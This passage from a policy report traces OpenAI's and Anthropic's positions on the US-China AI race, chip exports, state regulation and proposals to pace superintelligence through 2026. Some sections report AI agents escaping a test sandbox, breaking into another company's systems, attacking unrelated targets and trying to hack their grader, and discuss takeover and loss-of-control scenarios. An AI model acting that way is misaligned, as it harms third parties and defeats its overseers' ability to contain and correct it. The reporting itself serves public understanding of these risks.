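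Lehane also introduces a right he calls freedom of intelligence, the freedom to use and benefit from AGI. He says it needs protection from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". He was thus presenting domestic regulation, which Altman had requested two years earlier, as an obstacle to the freedom America was supposed to defend.

State legislators had already proposed 781 AI bills that year. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), Lehane's central proposal was that companies would voluntarily share information and give the federal government access to their models in return for protection from some state rules. These included rules on the security of the most advanced models, and he gave California's SB 1047 as an example. That bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of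 the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

He argued that state laws slow down only one side because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of every domestic safety law, including the federal licences that Altman had proposed, so anyone who accepts the argument without a limit has a reason to reject all such laws.

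**Copyright.** OpenAI wanted American companies to remain free to train models on copyrighted material. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would ignore Western copyright and probably had the same data already, so a restriction would handicap American laboratories and do little for authors. The New York Times had been suing OpenAI over its use of articles since December 2023. If training data affect who leads, the argument has some force, but it doesn't show that companies should get the data for free, since they could pay for it as they pay for chips.

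The Biden administration had just divided the world into three tiers for AI chip exports. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move most countries into the top one.

| Tier | Countries under OpenAI's proposal | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Allies and others that commit to democratic AI principles, with a low risk of leaking chips to China | No national caps on computing power, but security requirements |
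| II | Countries that have failed to stop controlled technology from reaching China or its partners | Stricter security, with a route into Tier I |
| III | China and a few countries aligned with it | No access to democratic AI systems |

Lehane described this policy in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that preferred to build on democratic systems. He called the aim "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would depend on American AI.

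On 7 May 2025, OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centres on their own soil, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and finance local start-ups. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. The company aimed to begin with ten countries or regions. It presented the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI, although the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. *Would an American victory keep power in democratic hands?* discusses how that partnership affects the case for calling the programme democratic.

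The next day Altman returned to the Senate for the hearing on winning the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe and make companies get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had asked the Senate for licensing and testing before release. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a licence for only the few most powerful models is narrower than a broad European system. But he was no longer asking for even that licence, although models had become much more capable.

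By October 2025 OpenAI was applying the argument to electricity. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that keeping the lead in AI depended on chips, data, talent and energy, and praised the Department of Energy for moving to streamline the state-by-state procedures that delayed new energy projects.

### Winning customers or withholding chips

Altman was still making the case for democratic AI in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, traces the argument from the op-ed through Altman's later appearances before Congress and discusses it alongside a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted tighter export controls on chips.

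Both companies say they want democracies to lead, but they measure a lead differently. If it is measured by how many countries use American AI, restricting sales to a neutral country is a mistake, because that country may turn to Huawei. If it is measured by how many months China would need to catch up, controlling chips matters more than gaining customers, and an exporter should worry about every country from which chips might be smuggled. OpenAI's three tiers are meant to serve both aims. They would exclude China while giving most other buyers as many chips as they wanted, which works only if those buyers keep the chips from being diverted.

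There is a similar disagreement about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's permission. Altman wrote in the op-ed that such models would help America win over developers abroad, and OpenAI released two in 2025. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Anthropic had released none by August 2026 and had declined to endorse them that July.

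Openness is hard to reconcile with the op-ed's first proposal, because a company that publishes a model's weights also gives them to China. OpenAI deals with this by publishing the weights of weaker models and keeping its best ones closed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides of the argument, since OpenAI backed investment in open AI while selling closed models.

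### A second danger, closer to home

During 2026 Altman began to describe another bad future, in which the winner is American. In the April principles, he writes that power will be held either by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or by people in a decentralised way. This is again a choice between two futures, but with companies in place of dictators. Those companies would include OpenAI if it won by too much.

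In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They call for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when safety work or society needs time to catch up, partly because, they say, the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. They also announce that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher and may have AI doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They want AI to help with alignment, but the same automation would speed up the development they may need to slow down.

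Loss of control became less theoretical that summer when, during a test, an OpenAI system accidentally got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and broke into another company's computers to find an answer. Altman told Fortune that this was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. Later in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to develop international tools for slowing AI down. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and he had discussed such tools with the White House, according to Axios.

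He nevertheless worried that fear of losing control of AI could lead the public to accept rule by a few trusted companies or officials in return for protection. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said that some people were so nervous about losing control that they wanted to trade a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's concern is also a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's government project. Its implications for his own proposals are less clear, since an authority able to stop a laboratory from training a model would also hold a great deal of power.

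In September Altman argued that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while competing for leadership. He also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, gives a more detailed version, which proposes common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It keeps the older theme of American leadership in a section headed "The United States should lead", where leading means writing the rules, as it did in May 2023.

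### Three ways it could end

In mid-October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the world might develop superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this on 19 October. Huxiu, which retells the story at length, attributes it to two people with knowledge of the meeting, so the account of these private remarks is second-hand.

He preferred an international agency like the IAEA. Companies could continue their research, but would face inspections and safety requirements once their models crossed certain thresholds.

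Altman named another option after Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had once suggested an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The leading companies would merge, or do their most advanced work through one institution that supplied models to the participating countries. By 2026, Hassabis was proposing something much more limited, a standards body that would test models before release.

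In the last option, a single company pulls so far ahead through recursive self-improvement that it can cut off its rivals' supply of chips. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) repeats the phrase "melt everyone else's GPUs" for this, referring to the processors that run AI. Altman named the option after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an act might be needed to stop others from building a dangerous system, and had said that he was not recommending it. Altman told his staff that he thought this option was very bad.

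That last option would resemble Aschenbrenner's plan if a government took the company's place. In his plan, the United States wins so decisively that its rivals give up their own projects. Altman reportedly objected to one firm controlling the future of AI. He hasn't said clearly whether a country that far ahead would trouble him as much, and the op-ed is consistent with either answer.

He also told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which approach to promote. Until companies or governments agreed on something, OpenAI could not risk giving up its competitive position. Its rivals could say the same, so preferring an agency would change nobody's behaviour until the agency existed. Altman again argued against a single superintelligence in a podcast interview later that month (discussed by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

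### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published their clearest statement about loss of control since 2023. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first question would be whether researchers could still monitor what the system was doing.

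Altman and Brockman warn that even an AI system that follows human intentions could become too advanced for people to understand or control, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This warning goes further than most versions of the racing view, which treat an aligned American superintelligence as the goal.

They suggest using perplexity, along with other tests, to tell when a model is approaching a threshold. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A score of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's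 IQ and has begun to publish its own results, even though competitors could learn from them.

Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on exam questions that models soon master. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and later training can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions much. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore probably miss some of the abilities that matter most. Companies would also have to use the same test text, and none of them could have trained on it.

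Constantin notes that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it wants common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The statement came hours after Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic (see *Amodei's case for keeping the lead while slowing down*).

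### What remains of the two futures

By the end of 2026 Altman had dropped the claim that there is no third option, but he still preferred democratic AI to authoritarian AI. He now recognised at least two other bad outcomes, rule by a few companies and loss of control. He also wrote with Brockman that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. That position does not follow from the op-ed, which presented an authoritarian future as the only alternative to an American-led one.

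Altman still thought it better for democracies to lead than for dictatorships to. He repeated the contrast in July, after he had begun to warn about the power of companies, and in October he still wanted the most powerful models to be American. The November statement acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in building the most capable systems, and it would let them keep competing under common rules. On balance, he has extended his earlier position to include limits on the race, though those limits do not yet exist.

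The hard case is China refusing the limits. In the op-ed, Altman prefers an American lead to an authoritarian one, and in the November statement he prefers no superintelligence to one that nobody controls. These preferences don't determine how much risk of losing control America should accept to prevent an authoritarian victory, which is the choice a racing government believes it faces. He came closest to an answer in September, when he said that neither country should risk losing control to beat the other. If he meant this without exceptions, America should stop at a dangerous threshold even if China did not, and his position would no longer be a case for racing. His reported remarks to staff a month later, about not giving up OpenAI's position before others agreed to act, suggest that he had not gone that far.

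### The commercial objection

Most of what OpenAI requested in the name of democratic AI would have made or saved it money. Data centres and power plants would let it serve more customers. Looser copyright rules would make its training data cheaper, and a single federal framework would spare it the cost of complying with many state laws. The export plan would open most of the world to American products and shut out Huawei. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* says the op-ed has a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

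OpenAI's incentives have also become more conventional. In 2023 Altman assured senators that binding caps limited what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI dropped the caps when it reorganised in 2025, and by October 2026 it was preparing to go public, according to Huxiu. Altman's calls for restraint now draw suspicion too. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared the news to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion, because Altman runs one of the companies driving that progress.

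The best reply is that a company can profit from a policy that the country needs. Arms manufacturers profit from rearmament whether or not the threat is real. Critics can also find a selfish motive for almost anything OpenAI proposes. If it opposes regulation, they can say it wants to save money. If it supports regulation, they can say it wants protection from start-ups that could not afford to comply, a concern that Huxiu attributes to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. An accusation that fits both a policy and its opposite is weak evidence about either. Altman was also worried about superintelligence before OpenAI existed, and the company says it gave something up in the September pause.

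This reply defends the premise that an authoritarian lead would be dangerous, but it does much less to support the particular requests. Someone with no stake in OpenAI who feared both a Chinese victory and loss of control would make better protection for model weights one of their first requests, and might also ask for more electricity. They would find it much harder to justify free use of copyrighted books or an exemption from state safety laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation. They would also have had little reason to abandon the licences that Altman proposed in 2023.

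## Amodei's case for keeping the lead while slowing down

Altman never settled how far America should slow down if China refuses to, but Dario Amodei says American companies can slow down as much as their lead over China allows and no more. He also wants the US government to lengthen that lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Aschenbrenner had wanted to save the lead and use it to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion. By September 2026, Amodei thought the explosion might be starting and wanted to begin using the lead at once.

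### The entente

Amodei first described his strategy in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, science and prosperity. He called it an "entente", an alliance of democracies. The allies would secure their supply chains, build quickly, and deny authoritarian states both advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the next step, in which the allies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" while sharing its benefits, the carrot, with more and more countries that supported the alliance. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain. The alliance could also use AI to get around censorship in those countries, which might help their citizens democratise them.

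This resembles the offer that Aschenbrenner wanted America to make after it had clearly won. Amodei would make it earlier, and to neutral countries first, to isolate an adversary gradually. His plan still depends on a nuclear-armed government peacefully accepting permanent military inferiority. If the Chinese Communist Party accepted, it would be taking help from people who hoped to end its rule. The magazine *Current Affairs* calls the scheme a simplistic contest between good democracies and bad autocracies. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it would damage America's own security (see *The critics' case that winning does not protect the winner*).

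### Chips after DeepSeek

In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a White House security official in Donald Trump's first term, asked the incoming administration for strong export controls on chips in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields of science and engineering by 2027.

Later that month, many people concluded from the success of DeepSeek's R1 that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had apparently matched American models for very little money. But Amodei argued that the controls were now "more existentially important than they were a week ago", in an essay quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*.

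Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, that DeepSeek's low costs did not surprise him because the cost of reaching any given level of ability had been falling for years. He rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He also argued that cheaper training doesn't make chips less important, since companies spend the savings on smarter models. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips by then, but whether China did would depend on export controls.

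If China got the chips, Amodei argued, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces his reason for fearing this. Even with equally good AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and its huge industrial base could turn that effort into a commanding lead. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Amodei wasn't sure how long that would last, but thought a temporary lead might become lasting because AI helps to build better AI.

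Anthropic kept arguing for export controls over the next eighteen months. In Senate testimony in December 2025, its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in America's lead. Chhabra (2025) added that Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. When Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

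### From moving fast to slowing down

The first version of Amodei's present plan appeared in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word essay from January 2026. Amodei feared that AI might seize power, that autocracies might use it for repression, and that individuals might use it to make biological weapons. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he argued that democracies therefore had to move fast enough to outpace the autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. He thought it hopeless to stop AI or slow it substantially, because others would carry on, but he saw room to slow it slightly. Denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build more carefully.

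Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supported the chip controls but thought such adversarial language made a good outcome less likely. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he also complained that Amodei had in effect reaffirmed his commitment to racing.

By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei considered his earlier requests, such as transparency rules and export controls, insufficient. He still wanted the democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described as Cold War logic. In July, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, training their models on the answers of better ones (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The same month, employees of AI companies signed a petition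 that called to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*). Anthropic publicly supported the petition, and Amodei took his next title from that phrase.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic. In the essay, he says two developments changed his mind (Amodei, 2026).

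The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was that summer's escape at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he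 asked every leading company to act as if the OpenAI escape had been its own.

Amodei did not support the call for a six-month pause in 2023, and he still thinks it made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

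His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts, such as those of the testing organisation METR, roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever others did.
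2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

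The second step addresses the rivalry among American laboratories. Aschenbrenner wanted to end it by merging them, but Amodei would keep them separate and slow them down together. He can therefore say that the companies need not lose their commercial positions by slowing down, since none would gain on the others.

China would be outside that arrangement until the third step succeeded, so Amodei argues that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

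### How chip controls pay for the slowdown

If the leader slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the leader loses half a month of its lead every month, so a head start would soon run out. Chip controls help by slowing the rival too. As an illustration, the table assumes that the United States starts 12 months ahead, measured in months of full-speed progress, and then slows to half speed.

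| Speed of Chinese projects | US lead after one year | US lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 months | None |
| Three-quarters speed | 9 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 12 months |

Amodei says that America can slow down without sacrificing its lead. This depends on somebody slowing China as well, either by agreement or by restricting its supplies. America could then go slowly for as long as it liked.

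This is why Amodei, in an essay about safety, asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants action against distillation and better security at AI companies, because a rival that can copy the leader's work can advance faster than its own chips would allow. Anthropic takes a similar position in its paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that America and its allies already have a large advantage in computing power and mostly need to avoid squandering it. This strategy depends on whether the controls work, which *Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?* examines.

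### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) begins by explaining why he runs a company that builds AI when he is so worried about it. His answer is a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and competition pushes the others to copy them.

Amodei's best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

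Amodei insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both. That is a bad tradeoff if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence.

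Amodei still supports a form of racing between countries. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build it first. His other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever lost that belief.

### Five principles for a law

Most of the November essay is about legislation. Amodei wants a law on the most advanced models with five elements.

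1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess each new model when it began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary step from September would become compulsory.
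4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would block models that crossed set thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh also points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train models. Altman asked the Senate for something similar in 2023 and later dropped the idea. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas OpenAI sought protection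 from some state rules in 2025.

Anthropic adopted parts of this framework at once. It delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks and began a trial 14-day waiting period (*Does a lead get spent on safety?* covers how much time this gained). Amodei also backs three bills to tighten the chip controls. To people who object that China will not wait, he replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

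### "A gift to China"

That reply did not satisfy the hawks. Days before the September essay, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger, but he drew the opposite lesson from it, since Bessent thought America could not pause. President Trump answered the essay with a post saying that whoever wins AI, wins.

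Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the hawkish case at more length. Leavy argues that a country can win either by supplying the open-weight models on which the rest of the world builds or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would hurt both efforts. Nobody can continuously inspect an open-weight model or withdraw it once people have downloaded it, so rules that require either would discourage American companies from releasing any. China is already ahead in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months.

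The point about open models is fair, but it concerns competition for customers, which Leavy counts as part of the lead. Amodei measures the lead by capability alone. He has a direct answer on superintelligence, because his limit forbids American companies to slow down so much that China overtakes them. A better argument for the hawks would be that nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to obey that limit, and that a government that discovered its mistake late might not recover.

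Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) was therefore too sweeping when it reported in December that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Is a Chinese lead so dangerous?

Critics on the other side ask why a Chinese lead would be a disaster. In September Amodei gave two reasons. He said Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if they escaped those risks, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

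Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Different countries could lead in test scores, hacking, robotics and the number of factories using AI. A better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because somebody must still find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. To show a danger, Amodei would have to name a specific ability that one side had and the other could not counter, and say how long the gap would last.

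Amodei's essay on DeepSeek supplies part of the missing argument. He feared that if China's AI equalled that of the democracies, its factories would make it stronger overall. That is a reason for democracies to want better AI than China's, but it doesn't show that a lead of a few months either way would decide anything. Without support for that claim, the case for a strict limit on slowing down is much weaker. *Would the first to superintelligence gain decisive power?* addresses this question.

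Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This seems unfair, because Amodei allows for both outcomes. His contrast between Chinese developers and careful American companies is the weaker part of his statement. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers neglect alignment, and the worst incident in Amodei's own essay happened at OpenAI.

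### Who should set the pace

Shultz also complains that the founder of a technology company has no business recommending foreign policy. Amodei does have a stake in the policies he recommends, because Anthropic competes with Chinese models and most of his proposals would hinder them.

The political scientist Dave Karpf raises the same suspicion about the domestic half of the plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he could revise them whenever they hindered the company. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and the government can impose ruinous fines, but an evaluator whom Anthropic invites in has no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, because if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply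 for jobs at the company. He thinks the evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Amodei's texts address some of this criticism. In September he had already asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November principles add licensed testers and an agency able to stop a training run. These powers could hurt Anthropic. But until a legislature enacts them, the evaluators depend on the company's goodwill, and Karpf's comparison stands. Karpf also remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The sale went ahead twelve days before Amodei announced the training delay.

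### If the lead is too short

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts much of the legislative programme but rejects the timetable behind it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows, so slowing down America alone could not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

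That last resort is close to Amodei's main plan. The two men disagree about what to attempt first, and about whether making AI safe will take a year or two or many years. Neither has shown his figure to be right. But Amodei's position has a gap on this question of time. He says what to do if the lead is long enough, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible. If safe AI is possible but takes longer than the lead allows, then under his limit, American companies should speed up before they are ready.

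Only an agreement with China would remove that problem, and his chip policy makes one harder to reach. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese researchers complained that he wanted both cooperation and containment. A policy adviser thought it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*).

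Some of the anger came from engineers, who would have to cooperate for a slowdown to work. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu disliked the race and expected it to destroy his own speciality, but he kept working because other companies would go ahead without him, which is much the same reason Amodei gives for not stopping.

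Amodei thinks the United States can hold talks with China while keeping its export controls. In November he again asked Washington to do both, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments had agreed to the hotline while the export controls were still in force.

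## How the US government took up the goal of winning

The US government adopted the goal of winning the AI race between November 2024 and July 2025. It mostly left out Aschenbrenner and Amodei's reason for winning, that a lead would give time to make AI safe. Officials wanted the lead for prosperity and military strength, and they treated anything that might slow American companies as a threat to it. In September 2026, after AI systems had broken into outsiders' computers, the White House got the leading developers to promise checks on whether their models were under control, but the promises are voluntary.

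### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body of twelve people who advise Congress. On 19 November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, it sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

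They asked Congress for two things, neither of which had anything to do with safety. The first was money and authority for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second was a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected the same day that the call for a militarised race rested on "threadbare evidence". The Commission's own summary put the United States ahead in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the programme, argued that America should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that this had happened. That is a sensible reason to prepare for a fast rival, but anyone who reasons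 this way can never learn that the rival isn't racing, because they will take a lack of evidence to mean only that the surprise hasn't come yet.

Axios (2025) asked Kuiken whether he had considered that people might lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His reply was about who should own AGI and did not address whether the owner could control it. His colleague Randall Schriver was not worried by the retreat from regulation, and said he would be more concerned by complacency while China surged ahead.

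### From an order to a plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The new order did not mention catastrophic risk. The problem it identified with AI systems themselves was possible ideological bias.

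It also called for an action plan, which the administration published in July under the title "Winning the Race". Trump's epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan concerns faster innovation, more data centres and power, and exports of American technology. The plan also took up the complaint about bias. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes a requirement that frontier models the government buys reflect "objective truth".

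The plan addressed risk more seriously than its title suggests. It acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of the most advanced models well, and it proposed research on interpreting and controlling them. It called for federal experts to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons. It also called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders to make it harder for a terrorist to build a virus.

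These measures are useful, mostly against misuse. But the plan did not discuss what to do if an American system escaped its makers' control, or when America might slow down to prevent that. It also did not provide for using any of America's lead to work on alignment.

### Overriding the states

The administration and its allies in Congress also used the race as an argument against state AI laws, as OpenAI had in its submission to the plan. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of those laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. He argued that American companies could not win the race under fifty different sets of rules.

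The December order also directed officials to draft a national law to replace state AI laws. The draft was to leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but the order made no such exception for rules on catastrophic risk. The White House (2026) later put forward a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

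Conflicting state laws can burden companies, especially small ones, but the race argument is much weaker against laws that deal with catastrophe. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It is hard to see how a company with billions of dollars to spend could lose even one month of its lead over China by writing and following such a document. Overriding the law without a federal replacement would remove one of the few American statutes aimed at the danger that is Amodei's reason for wanting a lead.

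### Selling chips to the rival

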